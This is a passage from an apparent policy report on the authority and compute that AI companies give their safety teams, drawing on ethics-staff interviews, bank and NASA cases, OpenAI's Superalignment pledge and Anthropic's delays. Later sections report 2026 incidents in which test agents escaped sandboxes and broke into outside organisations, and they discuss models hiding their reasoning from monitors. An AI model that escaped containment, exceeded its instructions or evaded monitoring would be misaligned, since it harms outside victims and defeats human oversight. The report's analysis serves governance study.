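The ethics staff did best when teams consulted them at the design stage, but teams often came to them only after training the model, when any serious change would delay the launch. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. This tactic is sensible when fairness and quality coincide, but it does not help with a change that protects outsiders without benefiting customers.

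Both studies found that the work suffered because nobody could measure its benefits well. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed most commonly said their employers judged them on work that generated revenue. Product teams tracked clicks, new users and lost customers, none of which measures avoided harm. This is the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. When ethics staff introduced engineers to fairness tests, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer.

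An intern in the study by Ali and colleagues had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost a platform more money than restraining it. He never saw such proof, and without it the company continued to favour features that kept people on the platform. This put the burden of proof on the person who objected, the reverse of OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

The same intern had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations especially harm staff without formal authority, because their influence depends on knowing the right people in other teams.

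Objecting also carried personal risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the person telling teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they resented it. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up. Rakova and colleagues noticed signs of stress in some interviews, and some interviewees had left their organisations within a year.

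Managers may not know about fairness problems at their company or the teams that work on them. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and fairness issues rarely surfaced. However, academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

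These samples are small and far from random. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The most frustrated staff may have been more willing to talk, or the most frightened may have stayed away, so the samples could be biased in either direction. Neither study counted how many warnings staff gave, how many changed a product, or how many were right.

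The interviews also took place before any large developer had published a safety framework, and they mostly concern ordinary products rather than catastrophic risks. An alignment researcher in 2026 with a salary, a compute budget and a team is in a stronger position than a volunteer in 2019. The findings probably apply best to safety staff who still have to persuade a product team, such as evaluators who get a model shortly before its release. Safety work still carries personal risk, since some employees resigned over safety in 2026.

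A company could learn more by recording each concern and what happened to it, as long as it separated the easy fixes from the difficult ones. Suppose safety staff raised 200 concerns in a year and teams acted on 150 of them, but on only one of the ten that would have delayed a launch. The overall rate of 75% would look good, but the rate for the concerns that would have delayed a launch, and so tested the staff's authority, would be 10%.

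### Proposals for more authority

At Rakova and colleagues' workshop, several groups recommended that people at many levels, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to committees and board members, have a veto over AI systems that nobody could overrule. The companies' written rules don't clearly give any safety body a power this strong, and it would have the drawbacks of a broad veto described earlier.

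A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed said their companies already used a milder arrangement, in which every product team had to fill in an impact assessment at the start and a committee had to approve any sensitive use. Staff mostly liked it. They doubted that a checklist changes much by itself, but the process brought in expert reviewers while the design could still change.

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked a wider group what AI companies should do. They invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities, think tanks and other organisations. Of the 51 who answered, 25 worked at AI companies. Respondents rated up to 50 proposed practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives average scores for some practices related to staff and authority, with two others for comparison.

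| Practice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before releasing a powerful model | 1.9 |
| Have a significant fraction of employees work on safety rather than capability | 1.7 |
| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Require at least two people for critical decisions | 1.4 |
| Have a board risk committee | 1.4 |
| Have a chief risk officer | 1.4 |
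| Have an internal audit team that reports to the board | 1.3 |
| Treat internal use of a model much like its release | 1.0 |
| Notify other AI companies before a release | 0.4 |

In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, a majority of respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 practices, and 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before a release. Even if everyone who did not respond had disagreed, 54% of those invited would still have supported such assessments. The choice of whom to invite matters more than the non-responses, because the researchers looked for people with a record in AI safety and governance and acknowledge a probable bias towards experts they already knew.

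Company employees were more favourable than academics on average, scoring 1.54 compared with 1.16. They were less keen on pausing, scoring 1.4 compared with 1.9 for everyone else, but the sample was so small that this gap could be due to chance.

High agreement does not show that a practice reduces risk. The survey collected opinions, not results, and its statements were vague enough that people with very different views could accept them. An expert who wanted 5% of staff on safety and one who wanted 50% could both agree with "a significant fraction". Respondents also did not have to say what they would give up in return, which is the hard part of an allocation decision.

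Agreement also does not show that companies will act. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence that the leading developers had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. Three years later, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were still urging Google DeepMind to appoint a dedicated risk executive.

Expert priorities can also overlook sources of risk. The experts ranked treating a model's internal use like a release 45th of the 50 practices, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test.

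### Banks with strong risk officers

The evidence from banks includes a measure of how much risk each organisation went on to take, which the interviews and the survey lack. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies (parent companies that own one or more banks). Together, these companies held 78% of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007.

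Ellul and Yerramilli scored the strength and independence of each bank's risk management from its public filings. According to an earlier draft of their paper (2010), the score reflects whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also reflects whether directors on the risk committee had worked in banking and how often the committee met. Pay and meeting frequency are imperfect signs of influence, but outsiders can check them, and they indicate real authority better than a job title does.

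The main outcome was "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 13 of 252). An average fall of 6% on those days meant a tail risk of 6%.

Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the 2007–2008 financial crisis. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next. The 2010 draft covered 74 banks and defined tail risk by the market's worst days. In that draft, a rise of one standard deviation in a bank's score, roughly the step from an average bank to one scoring higher than five in six, was associated with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk.

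An alternative explanation is that cautious banks both take fewer risks and hire stronger risk officers, and the officers change nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. Banks that had high tail risk in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. A bank's attitude to risk seems fairly fixed, even after heavy losses.

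Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years to separate the risk officers' effect from the bank's character. A bank that is always cautious is cautious in both years, so its character cannot explain a change between them. But a bank might become more cautious, and then both cut its risks and promote its risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out with further statistical tests, one of which used changes in risk management at similar banks to predict a bank's own score. They concluded that changes in caution could not explain the whole result, but that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart. Their study is good evidence that strong risk staff and lower risk go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other.

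Investors may reward safety only during a crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk management had better share returns in the crisis years, but they found no such link in ordinary years. A manager who strengthened risk controls in 2003 would have had to wait about four years for shareholders to value them.

### Banks that had to appoint risk officers

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. This allowed a cleaner test, because some banks had to make these changes whatever their attitude to risk.

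*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that had to add risk committees and officers with banks that already complied. If daily swings in share prices shrank equally in both groups after 2010, the new committees and officers would explain none of the fall. The paper also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it.

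Risk fell after the law passed, but neither test showed that the committees or officers had lowered it. One test gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer raised risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar effect and attributed it to "moral licensing", in which people feel freer to take risks when managing those risks is someone else's job.

The two bank studies can be reconciled because Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having a risk committee or a chief risk officer matters, while Ellul and Yerramilli tested whether it matters how strong they are. By Ellul and Yerramilli's broader definition, every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so the differences between banks came from pay, experience and meetings. A bank that appoints an officer only to satisfy the law can give the post little pay and no influence.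 But the later study, by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, has the better method for showing cause, so strong risk officers may mostly be a sign of a careful bank.

This makes the board committees for AI developers in the White House accord of September 2026 a weak safeguard on their own. It would be more informative to know whether a company's head of safety is among its best-paid executives, how often the committee meets, and whether its members can understand an evaluation report without help. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015) describes limited evidence suggesting that a bank's overall governance determines how strong its risk staff are. If the same is true of AI companies, a law that strengthens the safety team but leaves the board unchanged may achieve little.

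### NASA after Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The presidential commission that investigated the accident described NASA's safety programme as "silent". Budget cuts had left it short of staff, independence and authority.

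The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On earlier flights, engineers had seen damage to the rings that the design did not allow for. Each time, they analysed the damage, found a reason to consider it tolerable, and flew again. They then took every safe return as evidence that such damage was acceptable, so the next, slightly worse case looked like a small step. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, managers and engineers mostly followed the rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly, and the danger could grow without anyone silencing a safety officer.

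These engineers' idea of what was normal changed. They did not cut corners, as the workers in Rasmussen's model of drift do. The same change could happen at an AI company whose model sometimes tries to get around its restrictions. If staff investigate 20 minor attempts and find no harm, they may file the 21st as known behaviour even though the model came closer to succeeding.

In 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged its wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Foam had broken off on earlier flights too, and NASA had come to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, very different from the silent one of 1986. Instead it found overconfident managers and engineers who deferred to cumbersome regulations rather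 than the fundamentals of safety.

Seventeen years after the Challenger disaster, NASA's safety staff still depended for their funding on the programme whose work they checked. A safety engineer in that position can object to a launch, but the people who want the launch decide how many safety engineers to fund the next year. According to Warwick, an aviation journalist, NASA had also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s.

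The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would control the technical requirements and every waiver, meaning permission to fly without meeting a requirement. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and, as Spaceflight Now reported, have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board wanted NASA's central safety office to have its own funding and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

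Independent control over anomalies directly addresses Vaughan's mechanism, because if the shuttle programme decides whether damaged foam is normal, it can redefine the problem without anyone else's approval. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, promised to comply fully with the recommendations, according to PBS (2003). NASA gave the technical authority to its chief engineer, who was outside the shuttle programme. In June 2006, the chief engineer and the chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still break off from parts of the tank. Michael Griffin, who had succeeded O'Keefe, decided to launch anyway, and the crew returned safely in July.

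The objectors were independent enough to oppose the launch openly, and Griffin, the head of NASA, had to take responsibility for overruling them. That is an improvement on a safety programme in which nobody speaks up, but the objectors could not stop the launch. They accepted Griffin's decision partly because the astronauts could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. The shuttle's safe return does not show that he was right, since even a launch with a one-in-ten chance of disaster would usually end well.

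The board warned that the energy for reform in the first months after the Columbia accident would "inevitably dissipate over time", as it had after Challenger, so it wanted organisational changes that would outlast the memory of the accident. The banks that suffered most in 1998 show that heavy losses may not bring stronger controls even at first. Anyone judging the changes that AI companies made after July 2026 should therefore reassess them in three or four years.

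### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers differ from banks and NASA in ways that affect how well safety staff can do their jobs and how well outsiders can study them.

| | US banks | Space shuttle | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of losses | Loan losses and daily share prices over decades | Two shuttles lost in 113 flights by 2003 | Incidents and near misses, but no catastrophe |
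| Known ways to fail | Bad loans, lack of cash, falling markets | Specific parts that engineers could inspect | Some known, such as misuse; others speculative |
| Outside authority | Regulators who inspect banks and set rules | Congress and accident boards, but no separate regulator | Disclosure laws and occasional emergency orders |

The lack of a loss record makes it hard to repeat the bank studies. With 72 companies, a correlation of about 0.23 between governance and risk is enough to pass the usual statistical test. With the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, the correlation would have to be about 0.67, so a real but moderate effect would probably go unnoticed. Counting reported incidents instead of losses could give the wrong answer, because a company with better monitoring will find and report more of them.

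Share prices would not help much either, because tail risk measures only what shareholders lose. An AI company could have stable share prices and still expose the public to great danger.

A bank's risk officer can cite past defaults when arguing against a loan, and NASA's engineers had damaged O-rings to examine. An alignment researcher who fears that a future model will deceive its developers has experiments and arguments, but no past disaster to cite. NASA's engineers convinced themselves that they could fly despite the physical evidence. Safety staff with weaker evidence are unlikely to find it easier to win such arguments, unless their executives already share their worries, as some AI executives say they do.

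Much of the data in the bank studies came from regulators, because banks have to report their finances in a standard form. AI developers choose most of what they disclose about their safety staff. NASA had no separate regulator for its flights, but after an accident investigators could examine its records and question its staff, and they published their findings.

AI developers can run copies of a model through the same situation thousands of times, while NASA could not fly the same launch twice. They can also keep a complete record of what the model did, as OpenAI showed when it tested its new monitoring on the July incident. These advantages over NASA shrink if models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

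The case for independent funding applies to AI companies better than the bank studies' estimates do, because it does not depend on what kind of accident people fear. A safety team whose compute comes from a product executive is in much the same position as a NASA safety engineer paid by the shuttle programme. An authority over waivers is harder to copy, because it needs written requirements and nobody can yet write a full specification for a safe model. But AI companies have some firm rules, such as which activity to monitor and which tests to run before a release. Each exception to those rules could require approval from someone outside the product and research teams, who would also tell the board how many there were.

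## Pledges, delayed releases and reorganised safety teams, 2022 to July 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a large amount of compute for research on controlling future AI systems. The team doing this research did not control its own funding. OpenAI closed the team less than a year later, and several people who knew its work said it had never received the promised compute.

### The 20% pledge

The promise appeared in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The team had four years to find ways to keep superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, under human control. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to expand the research.

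OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. The team's work would be in addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

Leike wrote that 20% of compute was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Some press reports made the promise sound larger than it was. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute it had secured over the next four years, which readers could easily take to include future purchases.

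### Refused requests

Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, gives the fullest account of what happened next. It relies on about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back former employees' shares if they criticised the company, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had never tried to.

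All of these sources said that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got much less through the company's ordinary budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but the sources said that senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

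Leike supported part of this account under his own name. CNN (2024) reported that when he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His statement is good evidence of a shortage, but it includes no figure for how far the team fell short of 20%.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and the company rehired him after a staff revolt. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work. They said he was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team's authority over its budget depended in practice on Sutskever's standing with other executives, and the public pledge was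 not enough to secure compute without him.

OpenAI may have had reasonable grounds for holding back some of the compute. The team had about 25 people when it closed. If a fifth of OpenAI's compute was about 20,600 high-end chips, as the estimate below suggests, each member would have had more than 800. A manager could doubt that they would use so many well in the first year, especially since the plan was to use most of the compute only after the team had built an automated researcher. But this doesn't explain why managers would refuse smaller requests from a team that had received far less than it was promised.

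In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, a problem that Wen and colleagues later gave to AI agents. But one of Kahn's unnamed sources said that the lack of compute had blocked more ambitious ideas.

Quarterly budgeting is poorly suited to a four-year promise, because at each review executives weigh a launch in the next few months against a possible benefit years later. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that they will favour the launch if their rewards depend on it. Kahn's account fits this prediction but contains no evidence about how OpenAI paid or promoted the executives involved.

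### What the wording allowed

The pledge covered a fixed amount of compute, so its share of OpenAI's total shrank as the company grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023. If OpenAI had secured the same amount when it made the pledge, 20% of it was 20,600 H100-equivalents. That is 1.2% of the 1.74 million OpenAI had at the end of 2025, or between 0.9% and 1.6% across Epoch AI's range of uncertainty.

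This calculation is only an illustration. OpenAI probably had fewer chips running when it made the pledge, about six months before the date of the 2023 estimate, but "secured" might include chips it had ordered and not yet received.

The wording also left open how much compute the team would get each year. One of Kahn's unnamed sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or perhaps 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. The table applies these readings to the 103,000 figure. A chip-year is one H100-equivalent running for a year.

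| Reading of the pledge | H100-equivalents in the first year | Chip-years over four years | Days of OpenAI's entire end-2025 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20,600 | 82,400 | 17 |
| 5% in every year | 5,150 | 20,600 | 4.3 |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,030 | 20,600 | 4.3 |

Under the most generous reading of the pledge, the team gets 20 times as much compute in the first year as under the least generous. Under either of the two less generous readings, OpenAI could deliver all the promised compute by giving alignment researchers its entire end-2025 capacity for less than five days.

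If Gan is right about early safety work, the same chip-years would give less protection in the fourth year than in the first. If the AI Futures Project is right about stronger models, they might give more. But a team can plan for late compute only if it knows when the compute will arrive, and according to this source, the team did not know.

According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team's share was only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. This agrees with Kahn's sources, who said the team got far less than 20%. It also roughly matches the least generous reading of the pledge, in which most of the compute arrives in the final year. The four years end in July 2027, so even if the New Yorker's figure is right, OpenAI could still keep a literal version of its promise, though not one that requires 20% in every year.

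The purpose of the compute also became less clear. In a letter published by the US Senate (2024), five senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". Their question mentioned neither the 2023 cut-off nor superintelligence. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of July 2024 that the company would keep its promise to spend 20% on safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI added that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team's.

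The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's reply, because OpenAI promised the compute to a problem and expected many teams to work on it. However, that problem was superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI described as separate from its work on the safety of current models. If the pledge covers AI safety in general, OpenAI could count filters that stop ChatGPT from helping with fraud, which it would need for commercial reasons anyway. The broader wording therefore lets OpenAI count this spending in place of long-term research that customers don't reward.

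OpenAI could have made a smaller promise that was easier to check, such as 5,000 H100s for a named team from September 2023. The team would then have known within weeks whether the company had kept its promise.

### Closing and dispersing safety teams

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's and Leike's departures, and reassigned the remaining members. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term risks of AI were still at the company by August.

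Kokotajlo spoke under his own name, but he had left OpenAI in April, so he was estimating from outside. His figures also omit people who worked on the safety of current models. He said that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Other researchers left for competitors. Infobae reports that Anthropic hired several prominent OpenAI researchers, so not every departure from OpenAI was a loss to safety research.

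Kahn reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They wanted to prioritise testing models in development over theoretical work about future ones. Several safety experts told The Information that keeping the Superalignment team apart from other researchers might have been a mistake, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

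There is a good case for dispersing safety specialists among product teams. Embedded staff can catch problems earlier, and researchers who study long-term risks bring useful skills. Goldman notes that some of the most effective ways of keeping today's models from writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons came from people studying how to control much more powerful systems.

But integration suits some safety work better than other work. Evaluators who test the next model contribute to its launch, while research on how to supervise a system smarter than people may not help any current product, and so may lose priority when a product deadline approaches. The Superalignment team existed mainly for research of that kind, so dispersing its members put its work at more risk than dispersing a team of evaluators would have put theirs.

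Integration also leaves unclear who can overrule a product manager. The Information noted that OpenAI's new structure seemed to concentrate power under Altman. He was also one of four members of the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI created that month to advise the board. If a manager rejected an embedded researcher's warning, the next people to hear it could therefore have the same commercial responsibilities as the manager.

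OpenAI continued to reorganise its safety staff in 2026. In February it closed its Mission Alignment team, a small group that promoted the company's stated mission to employees and the public. In March it placed safety under its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and security under Brockman. This connected the safety teams more closely to research. But two executives now had to coordinate the response if a model broke out of a test environment, because the company would have to fix both the model's behaviour and the environment's defences.

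### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its responsibilities among senior staff in existing teams (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). OpenAI described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

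OpenAI denied the Financial Times report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. A company spokesperson told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

As Constantin points out in an update, OpenAI does not dispute that senior staff in existing teams took over particular subjects, but it denies that this means the team no longer exists. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had the whole picture, while OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does.

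Their disagreement matters most for dangers that cross subjects. Suppose a model is moderately skilled in both biology and hacking. The specialist in each subject might not find it alarming, yet the model could help someone break into a supplier's computer and remove the checks on who may order dangerous materials. A separate team might find this combination as part of its normal work. The three specialists could also find it if Jain has the time and staff to compare their results.

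To answer this question, it would help to know whether the specialists still test models together, who sets their compute budget, and whether product executives decide their pay. An organisation chart would not be enough, because the team could keep its name but lose its independence, and OpenAI could also drop the name without changing the people or their authority.

Frequent changes do harm even if each one is sensible. The Financial Times, as cited by ETV Bharat, reported that the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and the chief futurist Joshua Achiam had all recently left, and that some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. Several senior business executives had also left or changed jobs, but turnover probably does more harm to safety staff without formal authority, as it did to the AI ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed.

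### Anthropic's delays of 2022 and 2025

Anthropic twice held back a model for more testing, once when it was a small startup with no public product and once just before a planned launch. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made both decisions.

| | Claude, 2022 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the concern | Amodei, according to TIME | Members of the safety team |
| Reason for delay | Fear of starting a race; more safety testing | Possible help with biological weapons |
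| Length of delay | About half a year | About a week |
| Reported cost | "Billions of dollars", in TIME's judgement | "Painful", but no figure |
| Outcome | A rival launched first | Tests found the model less capable than feared |

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had roughly 50 employees. TIME reports that Amodei decided against releasing it, partly to avoid triggering a race to build larger and more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023. Amodei later told TIME that he suspected his decision had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

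The reported cost of billions assumes that Claude would have had much of ChatGPT's success if it had been released first. That is possible, but Anthropic was the smallest and least well-financed of the leading developers and might have struggled to serve millions of users. The delay also helped Anthropic's reputation. According to TIME, many people concerned about AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety above money and acclaim, which can help with recruiting researchers.

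The decision does not fit the simplest race models, in which a developer with a close rival takes fewer precautions. It makes more sense if Amodei gave weight to harm outside the company, as the planner in the basic spending model does. The outcome fits the models better, since Anthropic's restraint did not prevent OpenAI's launch. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a certain kind of credible commitment slows rivals, and Anthropic had made no such commitment in 2022.

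The second delay came in February 2025, according to Infobae, citing Bloomberg. Members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own models, and Amodei was completing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

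Under Anthropic's policy at the time, if the tests had put the model in the next risk category, the company would have had to add safeguards, or weaken or postpone the model until it could. The safety team therefore had to establish whether the model belonged in that category, but did not have to persuade Amodei that the danger mattered. Unlike the AI ethics staff whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed, the team also had a chief executive who already shared its concern.

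The week's delay probably cost little compared with the possible harm. Infobae reports that in April 2025 Anthropic projected annual revenue of $2 billion, twice the figure of four months earlier. Its revenue for one week in February would then have been between $19 million and $38 million, and the delay put only part of that at risk because customers could keep using older models. If the delay cost $38 million and the tests would prevent a possible loss of $50 billion, waiting would be worthwhile if the chance of that loss was above about 0.08%. This estimate leaves out any effect on the funding round, but it shows why an executive might accept a week's delay and still refuse one of six months.

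### Comparing the two companies

These cases make Anthropic look more willing than OpenAI to make sacrifices for safety, which may be true, but the accounts of the two companies come from people with very different interests. TIME's account draws on interviews with Amodei and nine senior employees at Anthropic, who had reason to present the decision favourably. The account of the Superalignment team comes mostly from people who were unhappy with how OpenAI had treated it. Infobae reports that some sceptics also suspect AI companies of emphasising the dangers of their models to make the models seem more powerful.

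The cases also involve different kinds of decision. Amodei delayed two releases that he had doubts about, while OpenAI's executives had to give up compute every quarter for a project that other people led. No comparable account shows how often Anthropic refused its safety researchers' requests for compute in those years, or how often OpenAI delayed a model after a warning from its staff. Infobae notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta have also released advanced models later than planned, though a late release may have nothing to do with safety.

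Anthropic had about 50 people in 2022. It now has 5,300 and has dropped its earlier pledge to pause, so a founder's decision in 2022 is weak evidence of what the same person would do today.

Kahn's sources described only what happened to the Superalignment team, so their account does not establish whether OpenAI refused that team's requests for extra compute more often than other teams' requests. Internal records of compute requests would allow that comparison. If OpenAI refused 70% of the Superalignment team's requests and 65% of everyone else's, a general shortage of chips would explain most of the refusals. If it refused only 20% of everyone else's, the team's complaint would be much stronger.

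## Staff and compute moved to safety after the July 2026 incidents

In mid-July 2026, AI agents based on two OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked 141,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August, and Google disclosed three in September. In every case the model was being tested and the victims were outsiders.

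### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume, as it explained on 18 August. For two weeks, it also paused RL training on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned RL run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

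When OpenAI moved the paused Astra jobs to more secure environments, it put safety and alignment jobs first. Safety researchers could therefore resume work while other teams were still waiting, an advantage that doesn't appear in counts of staff or chips.

OpenAI called the cost of these measures "great" but published no figure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Much of the revenue loss would therefore occur months after the decision, when outsiders would find it hard to separate from losses with other causes.

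OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was its second in three months. InfoCom links it to several incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task, while The Insider links it to agents that exceeded their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other labs applied comparable standards.

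OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, according to thezvi's *AI #195*, so it lost only one release and perhaps two months by shelving the earlier model. Anthropic and Google launched new models at about the same time.

### Why 20% and 5–10% cannot be added

OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. This adds less than 20% to the compute used by a whole training run, because training also involves updating the model's weights. If inference takes 70% of an RL run's compute, for example, monitoring adds 14%. OpenAI told reporters that it would not pass the cost on to customers, since the monitoring covers its own research.

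Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a different figure at the end of September. He told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026).

The two figures are shares of different totals, and Chen's already includes monitoring. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and monitors agents that use 15,000 of them for inference. At 20% of that amount, monitoring takes 3,000 chips, or 3% of the company's total. If the company moved 7,000 chips from training to safety, those 7,000 include the 3,000 for monitoring and leave 4,000 for other safety work. Adding 20% and 7% would wrongly suggest that safety had gained 27,000 chips.

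If the monitored agents used 35,000 chips, monitoring would take all 7,000 and other safety work would gain none. OpenAI did not say in August what share of its compute it monitored, so outsiders could not tell which case was closer to the truth.

Chen's figure also covers only the compute moved to safety work, not the compute safety work already had. If safety work previously had 4% of OpenAI's compute, for example, it would now have 9% to 14%. If by "computing resources" he meant R&D compute, which Epoch AI put at roughly half of OpenAI's total in 2025, the shift would be only 2.5% to 5% of all compute.

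Even so, the amount is probably large. Five per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, as estimated by Epoch AI, is about 87,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times what the 2023 pledge would have provided each year under its most generous reading. However, OpenAI made that pledge for research on future systems smarter than people, whereas it uses much of the new compute to monitor its current models.

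Monitoring may also catch less misbehaviour as models change, even if OpenAI keeps its allocation at 20%. The company's earlier research found that reading a model's reasoning does not catch all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intentions. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

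### Anthropic's transfers and delays

In August, Anthropic claimed that it needed no pause and supported the claim with a 186-page risk report. A month later, its chief executive had changed his mind about the pace of capability research. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow this research as well as invest in risk prevention, so that prevention could keep up.

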